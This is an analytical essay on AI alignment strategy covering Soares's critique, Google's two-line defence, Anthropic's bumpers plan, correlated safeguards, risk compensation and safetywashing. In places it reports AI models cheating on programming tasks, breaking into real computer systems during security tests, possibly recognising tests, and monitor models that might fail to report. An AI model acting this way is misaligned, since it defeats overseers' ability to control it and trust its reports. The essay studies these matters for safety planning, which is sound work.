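In July 2022 Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, reviewed about a dozen approaches and concluded that most would not help with the central difficulty even if they achieved their own goals. He calls that difficulty the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities rapidly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. In the preceding essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that his pessimism comes in large part from almost nobody working on what he considers the central technical challenges, not from thinking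 the problem extraordinarily hard.

Soares thought that a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful simply assumed that truthfulness would survive the turn. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services to avoid building a system that could make the turn. John Wentworth was looking for concepts that any intelligent system would share, which might let people understand an AI even after the turn. Soares expected this to fail, but he praised it as a real attempt at the problem because he was judging plans by what they would achieve if they succeeded.

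Soares's readings were less careful. He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and admitted putting less effort into passing their ideological Turing tests than he should have. Several of the real researchers objected. The main author of the truthfulness paper's appendix on alignment had never thought that training an AI to be truthful was, by itself, a plan for the central problems. The appendix had predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties. Wentworth said he did not spend most of his time on the work Soares attributed to him.

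Quoting a researcher's published work makes a misreading easier to catch but does not prevent it. One reader thought that critics who quote published work and argue with it need not pass an ideological Turing test. But when Soares quoted the researcher Stuart Armstrong at length, Armstrong replied that Soares had seized on a minor part of Armstrong's method, which Armstrong had repeatedly tried to play down.

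The most important replies accepted the reading but disputed the danger. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considers do little to address a sharp left turn, but he thinks one is unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Christiano said he would be more convinced if the idea had come from examining many plausible approaches and finding that they all failed for the same reason, which is how ARC works. Another reader answered that stating the problem precisely may be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on problems they can state will never reach it.

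Soares was right that many of these plans would fail if the sharp left turn happened, but how much this matters depends on how likely the turn is. If Ngo's figure is right, there is an 80% chance that it won't happen.

### Google's plan as a chain of conditions

Shah was later the first author of Google's 2025 plan, which addresses this disagreement with an explicit assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Shah and colleagues accept that progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI takes over the research. They support the assumption by pointing out that large jumps are rare in the history of technology and that scores on broad tests have risen fairly predictably with computing power. They found only a few single tasks on which performance leapt from chance to above 90%. One was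 a set of maths word problems, where GPT-3's leap followed a more than tenfold increase in training computation.

Google's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, for instance by having two copies point out flaws in each other's answers so that a human judge can reward the right one. The second is to limit the damage if training fails. Google would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and having other systems monitor it.

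*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, finished about a year later, calls Google's plan the best from any frontier AI company but argues that it is too fragile. It describes the plan as largely "depth-first", meaning a single path in which each step needs its own conditions to hold. It lists eight of these conditions and argues that the whole plan fails if any one is false. The table gives a more detailed assessment, based on what Google's plan offers for each condition.

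| Condition the critic lists | What Google's plan offers if the condition fails | Class of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve without large jumps | Emergency work for occasional, limited surprises | Fatal if the jump is large and general |
| There is time to devise safeguards | Methods that fit existing training, and AI help with safety research | Repairable unless progress is extremely fast |
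| Somebody can tell which abilities are dangerous | Studies of how attackers could cause harm, and thresholds that Google can revise | Repairable |
| Tests reveal those abilities | Attack teams with extra advantages, and discoveries by users | Repairable if discovery comes before serious harm |
| AI used for safety research is aligned, or people can supervise it | Monitoring and restricted access | Repairable if the monitors are reliable |
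| Google spends enough computing power on alignment | Nothing, because the plan covers technical methods | Limit of scope |
| AI capable of solving alignment is not itself a mortal threat | Monitoring and restricted access | Fatal if that AI can defeat the controls |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Human researchers, with AI as an aid | Repairable if progress is slow |

The last four conditions depend on the critic's belief that Google's plan requires using AI to solve alignment, which is only partly right. Shah and colleagues describe automation as a way to speed up alignment research and say it is not their main aim, contrasting their approach with OpenAI's. But they expect that if AI progress accelerates, safety work will eventually have to use AI to keep up. The four conditions therefore matter a great deal if progress is fast and much less if it is slow.

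This changes the plan's chance of success. Suppose each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding (an invented number). If the plan always needs all eight, its chance of success is 43%. If it needs the last four only when progress is fast, and there is a 50% chance of that, its chance of success rises to 54%.

Google's use of its computing power is outside the scope of a technical paper, so a reader should not mark the paper down for leaving it out. Someone deciding whether to trust Google would still need to know how it uses that power. Shah and colleagues point out a similar gap in protection against misuse. If one developer adds safeguards and another does not, criminals can switch to the less secure system.

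### Multiplying the conditions

The critic gives no probabilities, but an example illustrates the complaint. Suppose a plan needs five conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding regardless of whether the others hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan will probably fail even though each condition is likely to hold. With eight such conditions, the chance drops to about 17%.

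Adding a second route that needs five different conditions, also at 80% each, raises the chance that at least one route succeeds from 33% to 55%. Each route has a 67% chance of failing, so both fail together 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). The critic wants plans to include actions that still work when the conditions for other actions turn out to be false, and credits Google's two lines of defence as a small example.

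The critic also wants alternatives within each part of a plan but thinks that alternatives to the whole plan matter most. If the conditions are independent, though, alternatives within each part raise the chance of success more. If the second five of the same ten conditions serve as backups for the first five, one for each step, a step fails only when a condition and its backup both fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance that all five steps succeed is then 0.96⁵, or 82%, compared with 55% for two separate routes.

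The critic may still be right in practice, because a backup for a single step often depends on the same facts as the step itself. Google's second line of defence relies partly on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Shah and colleagues warn that the monitors might be misaligned too and fail to report what they see. Whatever made the first line fail could then defeat the second too.

Counting a plan's conditions can also mislead. The critic admires *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and favours building the means to halt dangerous AI development and then using them. The critic thinks this strategy has the fewest conditions. But a plan with one condition that is 30% likely to hold is worse than a plan with five that are each 80% likely, and persuading rival governments to halt together could be as unlikely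 as that single condition. The critic accepts in a footnote that what matters is the chance that all the conditions hold.

### When multiplying misleads

Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by listing enough conditions it must meet. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won. One result cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the method was clearly flawed, because a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought and should be given a better chance of surviving the fourth. Yudkowsky calls Silver's kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

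Google's conditions are connected in a similar way. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers are more likely to have time to devise safeguards, and tests of current models are a better guide to the next ones. Suppose the first of five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and each of the others has a 90% chance if the first one holds. The chance that all five hold is then 52% instead of 33%.

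Multiplying also treats every failure as final, although people often notice failures and fix them. If Google's engineers could repair half of the failures in the original five-condition example, each step would succeed 90% of the time and the whole plan 59% of the time. To catch some of these failures, Shah and colleagues propose stress tests in which one team tries to show that an assumption behind the plan is false, much as ARC's breaker does, but with experiments on real models. They also expect gradual progress to expose mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve.

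People can repair a failure only if they notice it and have time to act. If Google's tests miss a model's ability to write crude malware, the company can add safeguards after the first misuse, but it may not get a second chance if they miss an ability to escape human control. A large jump in capability is therefore the most worrying failure on the critic's list, because it could leave too little time to repair the others. The critic suggests that governments require companies to have different plans for different speeds of AI progress. Google could begin by publishing what it would do after the kind of jump it considers unlikely.

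## Estimating how much a partial measure reduces the risk

The benefit of a safety measure is the chance of catastrophe without it minus the chance with it. Christiano's estimate of 0.4 percentage points for ARC is a difference of this kind. Any false comfort the measure gives people raises the chance of catastrophe with the measure, and if the difference is negative, the measure does more harm than good.

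The estimate starts with the baseline, which is the risk without the proposed measure, and this number can affect the result more than anything in the proposal. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover under five levels of political will. In the best case, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, he put the risk at 7%. In the worst case, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, he put it at 75%. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 0.7 percentage points in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

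Greenblatt's figures also suggest how much political work might reduce the risk. Moving one percentage point of probability from his worst case to his best would cut the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points, which is more than Christiano claims for ARC. But the figures are one researcher's judgement, and a real campaign would be more likely to move the world up one level than four.

People rarely know the chance of catastrophe with a measure in place, but they can estimate it from parts. Suppose the risk is 20% without a rule that requires companies to report accidents. Perhaps a third of possible catastrophes would follow an accident that the rule covers, companies would report half of those accidents, and officials would act in time on a third of the reports. The rule would then prevent one catastrophe in 18, which would lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points. If each of the three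 fractions were half as large, the reduction would be 0.14 points, and if each were 50% larger, it would be 3.75 points. An estimate this rough can show that the rule is probably worth a few pages of paperwork, but it can't show whether the rule is better than a measure that lowers the risk by 2 points.

How much a measure reduces the risk depends on what else is in place. If a law and a research programme would each halve a 20% risk, either one alone would cut it by 10 percentage points. Once one is in place, the other would cut it by only 5 more, so counting 10 points for each would wrongly imply that together they eliminate the risk. Other measures achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Safety standards and alignment research are an example, since Shulman argues that the standards mainly give the research more time.

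### Counting in log-odds

When the chance of survival is very low, nearly every measure has a tiny benefit in percentage points. In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed counting gains in log-odds instead. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base two, each doubling of the odds adds one to the log-odds. Doubling the odds raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. These gains are roughly 1, 17 and 5 percentage points, but they are equal in log-odds.

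Counting this way makes sense when later work will build on earlier work. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1% and ten successive projects each double the odds, it ends at about 51%. The first project adds 0.1 points and the last adds 17, but removing either one would lower the final figure to 34%. A funder who looked only at percentage points might have turned the first project down. Yudkowsky, however, predicted only a handful of such projects, followed by more bad news.

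Averaging log-odds over uncertain outcomes is misleading. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But the average of the two log-odds is equivalent to a sure chance of only 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would pick the sure 0.5% and make survival less likely. They would also have a reason to avoid research, because a study that revealed whether a plan had a 0.1% or a 1% chance would lower their expected score without changing the plan. When the chances are above 50%, they would instead accept some gambles that reduce the chance of survival.

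Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal compared using log-odds to betting only a fraction of one's money. Betting this way suits a gambler who expects many more bets, but his final goal is still money. By the same reasoning, people should choose between measures by the overall chance of survival, including the effect on later opportunities. They should average over their uncertainty before converting anything to log-odds. Log-odds are still useful for reconsidering work that scores badly only because the outlook is bleak.

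### Weak measures when the outlook is bleak

Karnofsky disputes the bleak outlook. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover, by which he means more than 10%, and that the odds are in the middle of the range, where extra effort makes the most difference. AI of roughly human ability might be extremely hard to align, but it might also be easy, in which case well-behaved systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the remaining safety research.

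Karnofsky considers three main objections: that AI may quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, that human-level ability may come with dangerous ambitions, and that a few hostile systems may be able to defeat many friendly ones. He finds all of them plausible but gives each less than a 50% chance. Suppose each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one would be fatal. The chance of escaping all three would be 22%, which is consistent with his claim but still alarming. He compares imperfect safety work to a bednet with holes in it. The net may still help, and the person under it may not get malaria.

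Karnofsky's disagreement with Yudkowsky greatly affects how much a weak measure can be expected to help. A measure that raises the odds of survival by a tenth adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival if that chance starts at 50%, but only 0.1 points if it starts at 1%. A funder who considers the two starting points equally likely should expect a gain of about 1.2 points, nearly all of it from the case in which Karnofsky is right. An undecided funder can therefore judge a weak measure mainly by how it would perform if the problem is moderately hard, as long as they still discount the benefit for the chance that the problem is much harder.

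People are tempted to leave out the discount for assumptions that may be false. Yudkowsky describes planners who meet an unwelcome fact, decide that everyone is doomed if it is true, and carry on as if it were false. If a planner does this three times, with independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is one in a thousand.

Jeffrey Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's goal of improving the log-odds but finds Yudkowsky's name for it, "dying with dignity", demotivating. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) he borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, so a good player works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plans for drawing one of them, however unlikely that is.

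Ladish's test for a weak measure is whether some believable route to survival needs it. A measure that no route needs would fail, however sensible it looked. Suppose a route requires good alignment research, a government willing to act and enough time, and each has a 20% chance of happening. The route then works 0.8% of the time. A measure that raises the chance of a willing government to 30% raises this to 1.2%, even though the other two conditions remain unlikely. Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan in this way.

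Readers of Ladish's essay objected that card players know what is in their deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. A person who can think of only one out may damage other outs without noticing. Drastic schemes to buy time, for example, look reasonable only to someone who assumes that no one else will find a better approach. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard under any slogan and that he knew of none himself, so much of the work is looking for them. He also said that the idea does not justify reckless or violent plans, most of which he expects to fail.

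One of these readers pointed out that an out may simply be that the situation is less bad than it looks. In that case, working on ordinary improvements is better than betting on a single rescue. This brings a pessimist much closer to Karnofsky than the two slogans suggest, because modest standards and competent engineering may save people if Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is.

### Safeguards that fail together

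Many measures add one more safeguard to several that already exist. If three independent checks each miss 20% of faults, all three together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if a shared cause defeats all three at once in 5% of cases, they miss those 5% plus 0.8% of the remaining 95%. That is 5.8% in total, about seven times as many.

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would appear to miss 24% of faults, including those missed because of the shared cause. An engineer who multiplied the three figures would predict that 1.4% of faults get through all three checks, when the real figure is four times higher.

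Shared causes also change which improvements are worth paying for.

| Safeguards | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Three checks with no shared cause of failure | 0.8% |
| Three checks, with a shared cause in 5% of cases | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a fourth check of the same kind | 5.2% |
| Three checks, with the shared cause cut to 2.5% of cases | 3.3% |
| Three checks, plus a poor one that misses half of all faults but is immune to the shared cause | 2.9% |

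Adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 5%. A poor check that fails for different reasons reduces the risk more than a better one that fails for the same reasons, so a funder who ranked the two by their individual success rates would choose the wrong one.

Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if they always failed together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to find out where real methods of aligning AI lie between these extremes. They took seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and judged which conditions threatened which methods.

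Dung and Mai found that training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one shared most of their weaknesses. Five of the seven failure conditions they considered threatened all three methods. Methods that depart further from current practice shared fewer weaknesses, but they were more expensive or reduced performance more, and companies in a race may refuse to use them. All but one of the methods were vulnerable to the possibility that a model would behave well in training and then apply what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere.

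Dung and Mai based these judgements on reading and argument, not experiments, and call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, in the table they list iterated amplification, an expensive method, as free of the risks of deception and of collusion between AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Their broad finding about cheap methods is more believable, because all three adjust the same kind of pretrained model using the same kind of feedback. It gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about stacking safeguards that share a weakness, and gives funders a reason to prefer an unusual method to a slightly better version of a standard one.

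### Anthropic's bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes a layered approach that he describes as muddling through. He compares it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, so that even a badly aimed ball hits some pins. Similarly, developers who can't be sure of aligning a model at the first attempt might still catch and correct their mistakes.

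Bowman has in mind early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would train such a model, test it with several largely independent checks, and look for the cause of any warning sign. They would then go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seemed responsible, and repeat the process until the warning signs stopped. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

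Bowman defends the plan by comparing it with the real alternatives. A proper science of alignment would be better, but he thinks it could take many years, while AI that can do much of AI research might be only a couple of years away. Developers probably won't wait, because of competition and weak regulation. He concedes that the plan means largely giving up on confident, principled arguments for safety. He intends it for the case where alignment is neither trivial nor extremely hard, and says that if alignment is harder than that, the plan would at least produce evidence of the danger.

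The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts at correction. The second is that a model that no longer sets off any warnings is very likely to be aligned.

How far we can trust the second hypothesis depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the checks miss 5.8% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example, and never raise a false alarm. If 20% of training attempts produce a dangerous model, a model that passes has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. If 90% of attempts do, that chance rises to 34% with the same checks.

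Developers would need 1.2 attempts on average in the easy case and 6.6 in the hard one, so a model that passes on its seventh attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on its first. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests may select one that passes without being safe. Bowman thinks that excellent and varied checks might stay reliable through thousands of rounds of adjustment, but that with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

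### Evidence on the two hypotheses

The evidence on convergence is mixed. In 2025 Bowman could cite one limited success. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 had cheated on programming tasks, and Anthropic reduced the cheating by adjusting the training, though it did not eliminate it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already reported both faults in earlier models.

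Anthropic had therefore noticed the tendencies, as the plan requires, but had not corrected them well enough. That counts against convergence, at least at the speed Bowman hoped for, but does not refute it, because Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards and could still train the faults out of later models. In October, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company published more examples of unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use. Staff may have found some of these because they were looking harder.

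Other companies have had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns. Under Bowman's plan, a developer would also stop a release after a warning. The halt also shows that a leading developer can reach its planned release date while warning signs remain.

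Convergence takes time, and Bowman says the plan works only if competitors and regulators give developers that time. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows that one company can create some of it, and the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But the delay applies to pretraining, and the bumpers plan repeats later stages of training. If each round took three weeks (an invented figure), a six-week delay at those stages would allow two more rounds.

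The second hypothesis is harder to test. Bowman wrote in 2025 that thorough testing could have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment found by then. But that record would not include a fault that every check had missed and that had not yet done visible harm. The 2026 incidents are slightly better evidence, because the models had real opportunities to do harm and the faults that emerged were ones Anthropic already knew about. However, staff who knew about a tendency did not always notice when a model acted on it. According to KTVU, they established that Claude had broken into three organisations only after reviewing 141,000 test runs.

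Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim very close to the second hypothesis. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion holds only if the arguments are reasonably independent. Some of the limitations Anthropic lists could weaken more than one of them at once. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low. That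 is some reassurance about present models, but it doesn't test the bumpers plan on more capable ones.

### What would refute the plan

Repeated failure in the same way would refute the first hypothesis. Bowman says that developers should then change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach. He does not say how many failures that would take, and a company under commercial pressure can always ask for one more attempt. The hypothesis would be much easier to test if developers announced in advance how many failures they would accept.

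A model that passed every check and then deliberately did serious harm would refute the second hypothesis, but only after the harm was done. Bowman suggests an earlier test, in which researchers who know all the checks build a deliberately misaligned model and see whether it passes. The checks are inadequate if it does, but a failure is only weak support for them, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model might go wrong. Checks that contradict each other about the same model would be another bad sign, and Bowman would want developers to question the checks before retraining anything.

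Wentworth raises a different objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He argues that people will probably survive if they can see problems with AI and fix them by trial and error, so work to reduce the risk should focus on cases where trial and error fails. If he is right, the bumpers plan might work as intended and still do little to reduce the risk, because developers would have corrected the same mistakes without it.

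That conclusion assumes that developers will do the trial and error well, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they will. If, as Christiano fears, developers apply workable methods badly, bumpers would be valuable. Wentworth's argument is stronger against relying on bumpers alone, since they help least when faults stay hidden or the first failure can't be undone.

Bowman himself expects both hypotheses to start failing once AI reasons much better than people do. He hopes that by then well-aligned systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research. An estimate of the plan's benefit should therefore include the chance that this research succeeds before more capable systems arrive. If it doesn't succeed in time, bumpers will have made the early systems safer but done little to reduce the danger from later ones.

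## How a partial measure can make matters worse

A developer that trusts its bumpers might train more powerful systems, and release them more widely, than it would without them. The bumpers could then increase the danger even while catching most faults. This is called risk compensation, taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. A partial measure can also make people less likely to adopt a stronger one. It can make a developer look responsible enough that regulators, customers and staff stop pressing for more. And it can postpone a failure until the system is powerful enough to do far greater damage.

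Critics often group these problems under the phrase "false sense of security", which Newsom used in his veto message, but they require different evidence and different remedies. For instance, better information may stop legislators from overrating a weak law, but it won't stop a company that knows how dangerous its model is and releases it anyway.

### Risk compensation

The weaker a safeguard is, the less growth in use it takes to cancel out its benefit. Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of each use of an AI system by 30%. Each use then carries 70% of its former risk, so the safeguard does net harm once use grows by more than 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The threshold is only 11% growth for a safeguard that cuts the risk per use by 10%, while for one that cuts it by 90%, use would have to exceed ten times its former level.

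This calculation should count only the growth in use that the safeguard causes. If use would have doubled anyway, the safeguard still removes 30% of the risk from the doubled use, so anyone who blames it for the growth needs an estimate of how much use would have grown without it. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of the extra use, which might justify some extra risk.

The best-known evidence comes from the first US car safety regulations, issued in 1966, which required seat belts and other devices in every vehicle. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He found no overall reduction in deaths, as he recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. That meant driving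 must have become about 20% more dangerous, and he concluded that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly. The rules had saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and non-fatal accidents had increased.

Other economists soon disputed the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra recklessness, but the safety devices' engineering benefit was far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, came closer to Peltzman, estimating that drivers' reactions left only a modest net benefit, though their estimate was imprecise. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* reports that most tests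 found drivers offset part of the benefit, but that those tests relied on aggregate data.

State seat-belt laws offered a better test, because states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so more of them should have died if belted drivers had become careless. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase in these deaths. They could also explain why some earlier researchers had found one. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison makes seat belts look harmful even to the people wearing them.

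Still, Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's figure of 5,536. Careless driving is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and may have been less likely to crash in the first place.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) extended the data to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in cars were 5–9% lower. The paper's main models show no increase in deaths among people outside cars, although some alternative versions do, including several that give populous states more weight. In the years Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5–9% fall in the first group is 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year, so deaths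 in the second group would have to rise by 35–63% to cancel the benefit.

People who compete for a living may react more strongly to safety measures. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, which left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. AI companies competing to build better models first may be more like racing drivers than commuters. The companies also have less reason than racing drivers to be careful, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

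*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that even a selfish company will hold back a model that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, and that releasing a very safe model is good for nearly everyone. A partial safety measure can move a model from the first group into a "dangerous valley" between the two, where releasing it is worth the risk to the company but not to society.

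As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model would be worth $1 billion to the company and $2 billion to society, and that a catastrophe would cost the company $10 billion and society $100 billion. The company gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 20% to 5% leads the company to release the model, and society loses $3 billion on average. If the work had cut the chance to 1%, society would have gained $1 billion on average.

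Safety work that starts inside the valley does no such harm. If the company would release the model at 8% anyway, cutting the chance to 4% saves society $4 billion. The objection therefore applies most to quick fixes for a model that a company is holding back, as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and least to work on a model it will release anyway.

More accurate risk estimates would not help here, since the company in the example already knows the risk. Guest and colleagues would rather change who decides, for instance by requiring a licence to deploy a risky model. They also want companies to guard model weights, so that a reckless group can't steal a model and release it. They argue from incentives and offer no data on how often AI companies behave this way. They still expect most alignment work to do far more good than harm if funders watch for these problems.

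### Crowding out

In the earlier example, the weak measure cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, and the strong one that would replace it cuts the risk by 10. If the strong measure has a 30% chance of adoption without the weak one, refusing the weak one cuts the risk by 3 points on average. Accepting the weak one cuts the risk by the same amount on average if the strong one still has a 12.5% chance (2 + 8 × 0.125 = 3). The weak measure is therefore worth accepting unless it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than 17.5 percentage points.

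The margin shrinks as the strong measure becomes more likely. If the strong measure has a 60% chance, the weak measure is harmful when it lowers that chance by more than 10 points. At 90%, a drop of more than 2.5 points is enough. Below 20%, the weak measure can't be harmful even if it crowds out the strong one completely.

Survey experiments on climate policy published in 2019 give some idea of how large the drop can be. Participants imagined they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also adopt a nudge, a rule that would put households on a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge would reduce emissions much less than the tax, but it would cost people almost nothing. In some experiments, everyone considered both policies, and only the order differed.

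| Participants | What differed | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Whether the nudge was available | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | The same | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online | The same, with the cost of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online | The same, with the cost of the tax stressed | 45% | 26% |
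| 400 online | The same, but with a pension nudge instead of a green one | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online | Which policy came first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Which policy came first | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online | Which policy came first | 70% | 60% |

The green nudge reduced support for the tax in all seven comparisons, by 8 to 19 points, and the drop was statistically significant in four. The pension nudge had no effect, so a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain the drop. Considering the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the nudge. Most participants thought the nudge would work at least as well as the tax, which probably made it easier for them to do without the tax.

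The last experiment also tested a correction. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, 72% of participants supported the tax even though they had considered the nudge first. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge. These results are encouraging, but they come from one experiment, and the crowding out that the explanations removed was of borderline statistical significance.

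These results can't be used directly in the sum above, because the choices were hypothetical and a drop in support doesn't always mean an equal drop in the chance of adoption. A tax whose support falls from 76% to 59% still has a majority, while one that falls from 61% to 43% loses it. A tax that falls from 45% to 26% may have had little chance anyway.

Experiments on solar geoengineering suggest the opposite. Spraying particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight would cool the planet without removing carbon dioxide, and critics feared that merely hearing about it would make people less willing to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this in Germany with more than 650 people, who could spend money on reducing emissions. People who had learned about the particles did more to reduce emissions than the others, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat.

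The fear that a partial measure will crowd out other efforts can itself do harm. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) ran a group game in which one player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary emission cuts. The others kept contributing after the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back from using it when it would have left everyone better off.

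People may therefore find a weak measure reassuring or take it as a warning. A rule that companies must report accidents sounds reassuring, while an emergency shutdown power may make voters wonder why it is needed. An experiment could test this by replacing the nudge with a reporting rule and the tax with compulsory audits.

Supporters of a weak AI law can easily make the same correction by publishing an estimate of what the law will do. The accident-reporting rule in the earlier example would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 18.9%. A legislator who has seen both numbers is less likely to think the law has solved the problem.

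### Reputational cover

Guest and colleagues also worry about safetywashing, which is presenting work as safety progress when it adds little safety. A developer might do this to improve its reputation or avoid regulation or a boycott, and safetywashing may cost less than reducing the danger. Outsiders find it hard to spot because the same techniques often make a model both safer and more useful. A company can therefore take credit for safety work it would have done anyway to sell its product.

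Suppose a company's voluntary safety programme cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points, but also lowers the chance that a law will pass from 40% to 30%. If the law would have cut the risk by another 5 points, the lower chance of passing it adds 0.5 points to the expected risk, and the programme does net harm of 0.3 points. A sincere programme does the same harm if legislators take it as proof that the company needs no supervision.

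Reputation can also favour safety, since a company that breaks a public promise gets the bad publicity that Karnofsky counts on. Outsiders can use the promise to put pressure on the company if they can tell whether the company is keeping it, but otherwise the promise protects the company from criticism. Critics who say the companies' scaling policies provide this protection therefore need to show what outsiders could check.

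Guest and colleagues suggest that governments pay independent experts to assess companies' safety claims and publish the results. The experts should expose bad work but also praise good work, so that companies have a reason to do it. Researchers should state which dangers a method addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable models.

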